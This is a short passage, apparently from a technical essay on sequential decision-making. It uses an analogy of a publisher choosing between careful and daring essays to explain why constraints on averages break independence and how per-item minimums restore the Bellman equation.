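By themselves, the careful essays are acceptable and the daring ones are not. If scholarly essays make up half of the output, the daring ones become acceptable too, and the publisher should prefer them. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constraints on averages in general. No judge could therefore value an essay without knowing what else the publisher was printing. If the minimum applies to each essay separately, the Bellman equation holds again, because the penalty for falling below the minimum is part of that essay's final score.
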